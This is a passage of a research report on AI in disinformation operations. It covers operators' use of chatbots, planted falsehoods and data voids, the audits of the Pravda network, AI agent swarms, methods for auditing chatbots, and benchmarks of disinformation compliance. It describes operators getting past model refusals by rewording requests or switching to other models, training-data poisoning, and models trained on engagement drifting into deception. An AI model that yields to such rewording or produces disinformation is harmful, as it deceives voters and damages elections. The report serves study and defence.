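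Operators once needed designers, actors or stolen photographs to make images and video. The MEK-linked group animated invented Iranians and gave them Persian voices, and Hanhijärvi describes AI-generated news anchors in Chinese campaigns against Taiwanese officials. The Bangui operator also forged government documents, starting from original design files. Operators rarely use one model for all of this. Claude didn't generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator had it write 1,500 image descriptions, probably for another company's model.

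### Publishing

The KGB could plant its AIDS story because it had a friendly newspaper in India. Disinformation operators today need a similar outlet, and AI has helped them much less with getting one than with writing articles.

The clearest comparison comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the tweets were worded differently. But the same model wrote them all in response to the same request, so account size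 is the most likely explanation for the gap in views.

Anthropic's cases fit this pattern. The Malaysian platform had about a thousand fake X accounts but showed no sign of reaching real communities, and Anthropic rated it two on the six-category Breakout Scale. The Bangui operator had a radio station, and Anthropic rated it four. The Russian desks could pass their copy to outlets that already had audiences, though the results ranged from a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views to material that aired. The former Sputnik Moldova editor's stories also appeared in several outlets in turn, so that each outlet seemed to confirm the others, much as the KGB's authors had cited *Patriot*.

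Operators without their own station or newspaper can try to publish through someone else's. OpenAI's February report describes a Russian-origin user whose articles appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October, describes two more campaigns that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. AI helps because an editor is more likely to accept a competent article with a plausible author. Since an editor still has to approve the article, news organisations have a chance to stop the operation by checking that contributors exist.

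### Replies and adjustment

Models can now produce in bulk the replies that paid commenters used to write slowly, but operators often use them to reply to their own posts. In a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader, the operators generated articles and then comments, most of which responded to those articles. OpenAI concluded that the aim was to create an appearance of engagement. The campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions.

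The MEK-linked operation had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were dealing with an AI. At one point the impersonation accounts sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 people at once. That is a tiny audience for social media, but these people had reason to trust the sender because the operation had taken over a real person's identity, which a model could not have invented.

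Operators have always read the numbers themselves to see what spread, then changed their tactics. The Malaysian operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards that tracked likes and views, and the Chinese company's team described repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences. Accurate feedback is hard to get, however. Much of what the Malaysian dashboards counted was activity by the platform's own fake accounts, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister. An operator who optimises for such numbers learns what raises the counts rather than what reaches real people. The request doesn't show who ordered the views or whether the prime minister knew.

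### Influence sold as a service

Several of these operators were selling their services. The makers of the Malaysian platform presented it as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, and sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, apparently without success. A French advertising agency ran some 70 fake news sites that took different political sides in different countries. The Kenyan operator used the same template to promote politicians and retail brands. The Rybar-linked user asked ChatGPT to edit documents that included a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

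Hiring a company lets politicians and governments deny involvement and buy a capability they couldn't build. AI makes the business easier to run, since one small firm can serve clients in many languages. Attribution also becomes harder, because investigators may identify the supplier and still not know who paid. This happened with the French agency, whose output suggested a customer with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In November 2026, Malaysia's government asked Anthropic for information about the operation against its voters, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

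### When a model refuses

Claude did most of what these operators wanted but refused or objected to some requests. One operator wanted to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that the security forces would go after them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the staff scores, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept them. In Malaysia, Claude identified a dossier as material for political defamation, and the operators negotiated softer wording and continued the work. A user at one of the Russian desks told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified. Anthropic mentions no refusals in the Iranian case, where much of the output was plans and manuals.

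The refusal in Bangui may have mattered a great deal to the people it kept off a list. But the operators generally responded to refusals by rephrasing the request and keeping the same purpose. Judging what the whole account is doing is therefore more useful than judging a single prompt, and in each case Anthropic eventually banned the account.

An operator can also take the work elsewhere if a model refuses to help. In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments, complaints from invented foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. The model refused to advise on it. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on the campaign,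 which had gone ahead. The report closely followed the original plan but left out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI then found hashtags and memes online that matched the report and did not appear to come from its own models.

Other reports by the same user described 300 operators in a single province and tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm those claims. The evidence that the campaign continued after the refusal is much stronger than the evidence about which model replaced ChatGPT, if any did. The user already had a detailed plan and may not have needed another model.

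Other operators clearly combine models. The person behind Dr Godsin used ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. The private company's team had access to a Chinese model but kept using ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a dissident. An assessor who sees only one provider's logs should assume that part of the work is missing.

The Takaichi campaign had little success. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each by late November, and most posts OpenAI found had no engagement. Across the unit's wider work, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments, even though the organisation had plenty of staff and text.

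### What a usable post costs

If text was never the scarcest resource, it is worth asking how much money AI saves on it. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, extends the comparison of writing and reviewing speeds by adding wages and the price of running the model. A worker who earns *w* an hour and writes *L* posts an hour produces them at a cost of

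*w* / *L*

each. With a model, the worker reviews drafts instead, *α* times as fast as writing them. Each draft also costs *IC* to generate, and only a share *p* is usable. The cost of a usable post becomes

(*w* / (*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

Suppose the worker earns $6 an hour, writes 15 posts an hour and can review drafts six times as fast as writing posts, and that each draft costs one cent to generate. These round numbers are near the middle of Musser's ranges. A post written by hand costs 40 cents. Reviewing a draft costs 6.7 cents, so each draft costs 7.7 cents in all, and the cost of a usable draft depends on how many the worker throws away.

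| Share of drafts usable | Review, per usable post | Running the model | Total | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.7 cents | 10.0 cents | 76.7 cents | 40 cents |
| 25% | 26.7 cents | 4.0 cents | 30.7 cents | 40 cents |
| 50% | 13.3 cents | 2.0 cents | 15.3 cents | 40 cents |
| 90% | 7.4 cents | 1.1 cents | 8.5 cents | 40 cents |

The model starts to save money when about 19% of its drafts are usable. Review accounts for 87% of the cost in every row, because a rejected draft wastes the reviewer's time and the model's in the same proportion. Review is the larger cost whenever

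*w* / (*αL*) > *IC*

which holds here until people can review 40 times as fast as they write. Only with very cheap, fast workers and an expensive model does the balance tip the other way. A model that costs a thirtieth as much to run would therefore cut the total by only about 13%, while doubling the speed of review would cut it by 43%.

Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. On average, the model became worthwhile once 25% of its posts were usable, with most results between 12% and 51%. For ten million posts, with 75% of the model's output usable, the average saving was $3 million, though it could plausibly be as low as $430,000 or as high as $9.4 million. These figures are rough because the wages came from a handful of press reports about Russian operations and the reviewing speeds from studies of programmers. The formula also leaves out quality, so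 it doesn't count the benefit to an operator who used to post clumsy English and now posts better English at the same price.

The same method shows why a ban does little when another model is available. Suppose a monitored model gives 75% usable drafts, a free, downloadable one gives 70%, and each ban adds an hour and a quarter of work for the operator. With the wages above, switching becomes cheaper once the company catches more than about one draft in 1,400. If the only alternative were writing by hand, the operator would put up with bans until the company caught about one in 34. When the downloadable model is available, strict monitoring moves the operator to a slightly worse model and adds little to the cost of the campaign.

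Musser left out the cost of maintaining accounts, which is often higher than the cost of writing. The $600,000 budget in the Rybar-linked pitch would pay for 1.5 million human-written posts at 40 cents each, but the plans also included local agents and large public events. An assessor who finds that AI has halved an operation's writing costs should ask what share of the budget went on writing.

### AI swarms

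Because review is the main cost, an operator has a strong reason to remove the reviewer. In the example above, posting everything unread would cost a cent a post, but the operator would also publish the bad drafts. A more capable system would check its own work, run its own accounts and decide what to do next.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) calls such a system a malicious AI swarm. Its agents keep separate identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need very little human supervision and can work across platforms. An ordinary bot network might use 500 accounts to post, in nearly the same words, that Clara Venn takes bribes. In a swarm, one agent might have spent months discussing football in a local group while another complained about parking.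 Each would remember its earlier conversations, and they could raise the accusation separately and even argue over the details.

The danger is false consensus. People reasonably treat the opinions of others as evidence, because independent people seldom make the same mistake. If 100 residents each guess a figure, their errors tend to cancel out. But if one operator controls 30 of the 100 voices and raises each of those guesses by ten, the average rises by three and nothing cancels the shift. Readers then mistake one operator's view for the agreement of 30 neighbours. The *Science* paper presents this and the other harms as conditional, since much depends on whether platforms reward coordinated messages.

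The later study of African countries, by Schroeder and colleagues, describes four levels of autonomy in these operations. At the first, people use a model to produce content, as in Bangui, at the Russian desks and in the Iranian institutions. At the second, the operation uses separate personas that people still largely direct, as on the Malaysian platform. At the third, agents respond to engagement and coordinate across accounts with less supervision. At the fourth, which the study describes as speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

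Evidence for the third rung appeared in September 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used agents built on downloadable Chinese models to handle every stage of a campaign. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, with minimal human involvement. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *NYT*, put the number of bots in the thousands. The Times relied on security researchers and on US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly, and it described the campaigns as crude. A month later, the Africa study still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. The two findings are compatible because agents can open accounts and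 post by themselves without remembering anyone or learning from the replies.

| Feature of a swarm | What investigators have observed | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Anthropic found MEK-linked workspaces with long-term files of instructions, approved sources and banned words | Each persona remembers its own dealings with a community over months or years |
| Separate identities | About a thousand accounts under central management on the Malaysian platform | Thousands of distinct characters that stay consistent without supervision |
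| Coordination | Frenkel and colleagues report hundreds of agents opening accounts and coordinating their messages | Agents that divide up the work and develop norms of their own |
| Adaptation | Operators read dashboards and test topics and formats themselves | Millions of small tests, with the best versions spreading automatically |
| False consensus | Posts written to look like spontaneous public opinion, mostly with little real engagement | Large numbers of people changing their views to match a majority that doesn't exist |

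Simulations can't fill the right-hand column. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) ran artificial campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded who saw what and how their beliefs changed. This shows that software can run and trace a campaign of that size. But the experimenter configured the beliefs as variables, so the changes don't indicate how far beliefs in a real town would shift.

The Africa study expects mixed operations to come before full swarms, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and established accounts while models supply volume. This fits the cases so far, in which most operators who reached an audience had a broadcaster, a large following or a willing editor. It also means that an assessor can't place a new case on the ladder from its posts alone. Either agents or a team with a chatbot could produce a fluent, varied set of accounts, so the assessor needs logs that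 show whether a person intervened between posts.

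## Checking whether chatbots, search tools and feeds spread falsehoods

A disinformation campaign can reach people who never see its posts, because AI systems can repeat false claims from the web. A language model may learn a false claim from its training text, and a chatbot connected to a search engine may take one from a web page it finds while answering a question. A system tuned to hold people's attention may also favour false claims because people react to them. The developer doesn't intend any of this, and usually the user doesn't either.

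Operators can try to exploit this by publishing planted falsehoods, which are false claims meant for AI systems to absorb or retrieve and then repeat. Some researchers call this practice LLM (large language model) grooming. AI systems also pick up many falsehoods that nobody planted for them.

### Slanted and false text in training data

Governments that control their press publish a great deal of free text on the web, where AI developers collect training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines the consequences in six linked studies, five of them about China.

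Researchers started with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long runs of words with them. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web.

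Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the researchers tested whether those models had memorized phrases typical of the state texts. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test for a causal effect, the team gave Llama 2, a small downloadable model, extra training on Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect, and so did a random sample of Chinese web text. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China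 is a democracy.

Commercial models showed a matching pattern. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, against about 50% for questions on other subjects. The last study covered 37 countries with a language largely their own. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English.

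Only the Llama experiment shows cause and effect, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training. The gap between languages could also partly reflect what Chinese speakers write without state direction. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations and rely on the combined evidence from all six. They measured how favourable answers were, not whether they were false, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. Their work therefore shows that a state could influence models this way, but it doesn't document a planted falsehood.

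In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) found a case where a model adapted for a particular country was susceptible to propaganda against that country. They compared Google DeepMind's downloadable model Gemma 3 with three adaptations of it: Lapa, made for Ukrainian users; Saiga, made for Russian users; and MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute built for Ukraine. Each model had to divide 100% between a factual position and a Russian narrative on each of ten subjects, including Crimea and the killings in Bucha. The researchers asked about each subject in three languages, both as a structured analysis and as a casual question, which gave 240 scores.

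In the structured Russian version, Lapa gave the factual positions only 50.5% on average, compared with 70% for Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga. The gap was widest on the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, where Lapa gave the factual side 30% and Saiga 95%. Both models listed similar facts, but Saiga labelled the Russian arguments as propaganda while Lapa presented them as a legitimate opposing view.

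Kamińska and Klynina guess that Lapa's extra training contained little political history and that Saiga's included Russian-language writing that rebuts these narratives. The scores also depended heavily on format. On whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma's score for the factual answer was 75% in the casual version and 35% in the structured one, even though the text it wrote in the structured version concluded that the evidence for that answer was stronger. These ten questions about one war show that knowing a model's intended audience can't replace testing it, but they can't establish a general rule about adapted models.

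A model can also repeat a false story without the false fact that originally supported it. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained copies of a model on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Arson arrests were presented as fact in 15 of 36 answers from copies trained on the false posts, compared with three after training on the corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and some answers repeated the story without the number 183. The false posts made up 1.76% of the extra training text, a much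 larger share than one claim would normally have in a dataset drawn from the whole web.

### Search results and data voids

A search-connected chatbot usually turns the user's question into search queries and gets back a ranked list of pages. The software copies passages from some of those pages into the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer, often with links. The ranking tends to favour established sites, and the model may recognise a dubious site. But if every page on the list repeats the same falsehood, the model has little to check it against except what it learnt in training, which may predate the event in question.

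This is most likely to happen in a data void, a query for which few reliable pages exist. False claims often create data voids because newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen. If eleven websites falsely report that police arrested Clara Venn, the invented candidate for mayor, a search for her arrest will find those eleven. The local paper's accurate coverage of her housing policy won't match the query nearly as well.

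One real example is the claim that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians a month dying as they tried to cross the Tisza river to avoid the draft. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* reports that the claim came from a Russian influence operation and that 11 sites in a pro-Kremlin network amplified it. Ukrainian officials had put deaths on illegal crossings at 70 for the country's entire border. Chatbots do much better on events that the world's press has covered at length. According to Lawfare, when researchers asked about the Bucha massacre, every leading chatbot except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

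*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most sources cited by the assistants it tested were respectable, but it also counted around 130 disinformation sources in answers about Russia and Ukraine, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. A link to a respectable source also doesn't guarantee that the answer came from it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which the linked pages failed to support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews.

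A fair test of chatbots compares them with what people would have found otherwise. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, made that comparison in July 2026. They took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The six chatbots tested debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. They also had a lower rate of complete failure than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the narratives most of the time.

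Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. The rarity of these queries limits what the test shows about everyday use, but it doesn't affect the comparison between search engines and chatbots, because both received the same questions.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The network that amplified the Tisza story is called Pravda, after the Russian word for truth. It launched in April 2022 and copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers onto sites in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month, so the non-profit suggested that the articles were meant for machines.

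*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (NewsGuard, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Many people took this as proof that Russia had groomed Western AI. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) put the figure at 5% and attributed the problem mainly to data voids. The two audits took place within a few months of each other but differed in almost every choice that affects the result.

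| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45, covering 15 claims that the network had spread | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure claims |
| Style | Neutral questions, leading questions and requests to produce the falsehood | One fixed wording for each prompt |
| Runs per chatbot | Each prompt once | Each prompt eight times, split between Manchester and Bern |
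| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Repeated the claim | 33.55% of 450 answers | 5% of 416 answers |
| Linked to the network | 56 answers (12%) | 34 answers (8%) |

A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a malicious user who wanted the chatbot to write misinformation. A chatbot that obeyed all of those and answered every honest question correctly would still have scored 33%. Chatbots also gave false answers to other prompts, and six of the ten accepted the false premise when NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. But NewsGuard didn't publish separate rates for each type of prompt, so an ordinary user can't learn from its headline figure how often to expect a false answer.

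Alyukov and colleagues tested whether links to Pravda sites appeared across all subjects, as they would expect if the network had groomed the models. Of the 34 answers with these links, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from the obscure ones, while none came from prompts about the three widely debunked claims. This is good evidence that data voids explain when chatbots *cite* the network.

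The study is weaker evidence about why chatbots *repeat* falsehoods. Only four of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim used Pravda links to support it. Google's Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, while Microsoft's Copilot gave nearly all the Pravda links. Most of the false answers must therefore have another explanation, such as other websites, training data or hallucination. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is unlikely because several chatbots made the same errors, but they didn't test it separately.

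The two explanations are also compatible. Data voids explain how a false page gets through, and grooming explains why someone published it. An operator who floods the web with articles will succeed mostly where nobody else has written anything. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operator exploiting voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this network translates everything. That is a reasonable argument that the network isn't targeting voids carefully, but indiscriminate flooding could serve the same purpose and cost very little. The network's low readership doesn't prove that its purpose is grooming either, since people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

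Neither audit examined any training data, so neither can show whether the network has changed the models. NewsGuard's work supports the claim that users could get leading chatbots to repeat the network's stories in early 2025. The later audit suggests that this was uncommon outside narrow subjects, though 13 prompts are too few to estimate a rate precisely. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, but it tested ten new claims, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbots had improved.

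### The fake video about James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos.

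The next morning NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, and the pages that AI Overview cited didn't mention it. Both companies had announced election safeguards in September, and Microsoft had warned that election information changes quickly and can be incomplete.

The Council on Foreign Relations describes the models as having absorbed the claim. But developers don't normally retrain a large model overnight, so the tools almost certainly found it through search. The accusation was new and reporters were still checking it, so the timing was ideal for a data void. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026), a fact-check dated 21 October, reported that the real Zyon Lewis said he wasn't the man in the video. A week later, MPR News' *Disinformation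 videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, described similar videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

Once the video was online, a chatbot that answered "yes, someone has accused him" was literally correct but misleading, because the accuser was fake. An assessor should therefore mark an answer down if it reports an accusation without saying where it came from. The video's 850,000 views don't show how much the chatbots contributed to spreading the claim, and nobody has published how many voters asked these tools about Talarico. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted AI systems or just benefited from them.

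### Engagement and ranking

Search tools pass on a falsehood when it looks relevant. Social media feeds can pass one on because it is popular. A typical feed predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or share each post, gives each reaction a weight, and ranks posts by the total:

score = *a* × P(like) + *b* × P(reply) + *c* × P(share)

Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 20 for a share. A post about Venn's budget plan has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance each of a reply and a share, so it scores 0.20. The false report of her arrest has a 3% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 2% of a share, so it scores 0.73 and ranks far higher, although it is less likely to be liked. Some of the replies may point out that the story is false, but they still raise its score. An operator's fake accounts can also raise it if the platform fails to discount them.

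Training a model on audience reactions to what it writes can also make it produce more falsehoods. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this for competition in sales, elections and social media. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The largest change was on social media, where a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

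The last figure means that disinformation nearly tripled, which could be a rise from 1% of posts to almost 3% or from 20% to almost 60%. Simulated audiences may also reward different things from real ones. Still, the experiment shows how a developer could end up with a dishonest model even if nobody asked it to lie.

El and Zou changed what the model wrote, whereas a ranking system chooses among existing posts, so it needs its own test. An assessor can follow the same accounts in two feeds, one ranked by the platform and one chronological, and compare the share of posts that are false. If false posts make up 3% of the ranked feed and 2% of the chronological one, the ranking has amplified them by a factor of 1.5. Chronological order isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, because it favours accounts that post constantly, as many disinformation operators do.

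### How to audit a chatbot

Assessors begin an audit by choosing which claims to test. A useful set includes well-known falsehoods that fact-checkers have already debunked, obscure ones with little coverage, and new ones from the past day or two. Assessors should keep the results for each group separate, since an average mostly reflects the mix they picked. The set also needs true claims that sound doubtful, because otherwise a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score.

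Each claim then needs a neutral question ("Did police arrest Clara Venn?") and a leading one ("Why did police arrest Clara Venn?"). A request to write a false article belongs in a separate test of misuse. An audit should also include tasks that people actually set, such as a briefing on the candidates for mayor, because a model's answers to direct questions may not match its choices in other tasks. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, eight models learnt false capital cities and preferred them on at least 95.8% of direct questions, but chose them only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often in a game that depended on the same facts. Some facts that passed the direct test still led to wrong choices in the game.

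Native speakers should check the questions in every language the chatbot's users speak, because a literal translation may sound odd or carry a political slant. Asking each question with web search on and then off helps to show whether a falsehood came from retrieved pages or from training. The assessor should also record the date, location and model version, because the same question may get a different answer a day later.

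Chatbots vary their answers, so one run can easily miss a problem. If a chatbot gives a false answer with probability *q*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 10%, four runs will catch it only 34% of the time, and it takes 22 runs to reach 90%. But repeating a few questions many times doesn't reveal much about other subjects. A standard correction for this is

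effective sample = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *N* is the number of answers, *m* the number of answers per question, and *ρ* how strongly answers to the same question resemble one another. Alyukov and colleagues had 416 answers, or 32 per question. If *ρ* were 0.3, these would be worth about 40 independent answers, and a measured rate of 5% would be compatible with anything from roughly 1% to 17%. Once each question has had a few runs, money is better spent on more claims.

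Auditors should write their scoring rules before they see the answers. NPR asked whether an answer opened with an accurate reply or challenged the false premise, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer with three yeses as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete failure, and any other as muddled. The middle category matters because an answer can repeat a false claim and also cast doubt on it. When asked about a false story that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NewsGuard's 2025 rules would count a claim repeated with a caveat like that as misinformation, while another auditor might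 be more lenient.

Ideally, two people score each answer without knowing which chatbot wrote it, and they record links to unreliable sites separately from false statements. The final report should give the failure rate for each type of claim, question and language. Estimating how many people receive false answers would also require data on how often users ask such questions, which only the companies have.

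### Defences and their costs

Developers can remove unreliable text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded blacklisted websites in every language and filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. A website blacklist will miss a lot of copied material, as the 12% figure from Waight and colleagues suggests. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing the network's sites, so its claims can enter training data through a source that few developers would exclude. Filtering by topic catches more but discards honest writing in Russian, possibly including the rebuttals that may have helped Saiga. Neither method changes a model that is already in use.

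Blocking sites from search results works immediately and costs little. But the Pravda network has grown from 150 sites to nearly 300, so the blocklist needs constant updating, and the same stories remain available from the outlets the network copies. Each site added also gives a company more say over what its users can read, so publishers need a way to appeal.

A chatbot can also warn users, or decline to answer, when it finds few independent sources. Suppose 1,000 people ask about poorly covered subjects and 50 would receive a falsehood. Declining every question would prevent the 50 false answers but also withhold 950 useful ones. A warning at the top of each answer would keep the useful answers available, though some people would ignore it. Microsoft took a narrower approach after NPR's test and stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared, but this does not address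 new false stories.

Journalists and fact-checkers can publish reliable pages on topics that have few. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, cited by NPR, suggests that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Writing fact-checks takes time and skilled staff, though, and it doesn't always work. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

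Users can ask a chatbot to recheck the evidence, and the digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield finds that this usually improves the answer. Developers could build in a similar check, but it would slow replies and require more computing, and disinformation operators can attack automated fact-checkers too. Developers of feeds and models trained on audience reactions can reward accuracy alongside engagement. That requires paying people to judge accuracy and losing some engagement, which is hard for a company that sells advertising to accept.

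## Testing whether a model will produce disinformation

Asking a chatbot an honest question about Clara Venn tests whether it repeats falsehoods by accident. To test whether it would help someone spread them deliberately, the assessor has to act as the operator, ask for a falsehood and record what the model writes. Assessors usually report a compliance rate, the share of requests for which the model produces the harmful content. That rate depends heavily on which claims they choose, how they word the requests and what they count as compliance.

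The main example is *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), a test from pattrn.ai, which monitors state-backed media. It gives each of 17 models from eight providers an integrity score, which is 100% minus the model's compliance rate. The scores range from 9.3% to 91.0%, and model size doesn't explain the differences.

### Choosing the claims

An assessor can invent false claims or collect real ones. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses invented claims. Half of its 2,200 requests concern false voting information in British towns, and the other half concern made-up stories about Members of Parliament (MPs). Each half combines four claims with 50 towns or MPs, which gives 200 requests for news articles. There are 400 requests for posts and 400 for replies,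 because each combination is requested from both a left-wing and a right-wing point of view. The other 100 requests in each half are for account biographies.

Because only one detail changes at a time, this design can show whether a model treats one party's MPs differently from another's. But the set has only eight claims, and some requests are harmless on their own. The 200 biography requests don't involve anything false, and one of the four stories about MPs is that they approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material looks harmless, so a model that writes it hasn't necessarily failed.

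Quelle and colleagues collect real claims with software that takes in about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. The software extracts the claims and removes duplicates. A language model then rates from 1 to 10 how harmful each claim would be if it were false and many people believed it. A claim that the government is about to impose martial law nationwide would be rated 10. Another model checks the claims against mainstream news and fact-checking sites, and those it finds true don't count towards the test scores. The researchers draw 50 of the more harmful claims each week, so a developer can't prepare a model just by training it on an earlier test.

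Some of the remaining claims are misleading or impossible to verify rather than false. For example, Russian campaigns often say that Ukraine can't win the war, a prediction that an honest person might also make. InfoOps Bench therefore measures whether a model will write for a state's influence operation, which is slightly different from whether it will write disinformation.

### Wording the requests

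Quelle and colleagues gave each model four prompts for each claim. The simplest is a bare request for a social media post, and the most elaborate gives the model a role, such as a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. None of the prompts mentions disinformation or the claim's source. Perhaps surprisingly, the models complied most often with the bare request.

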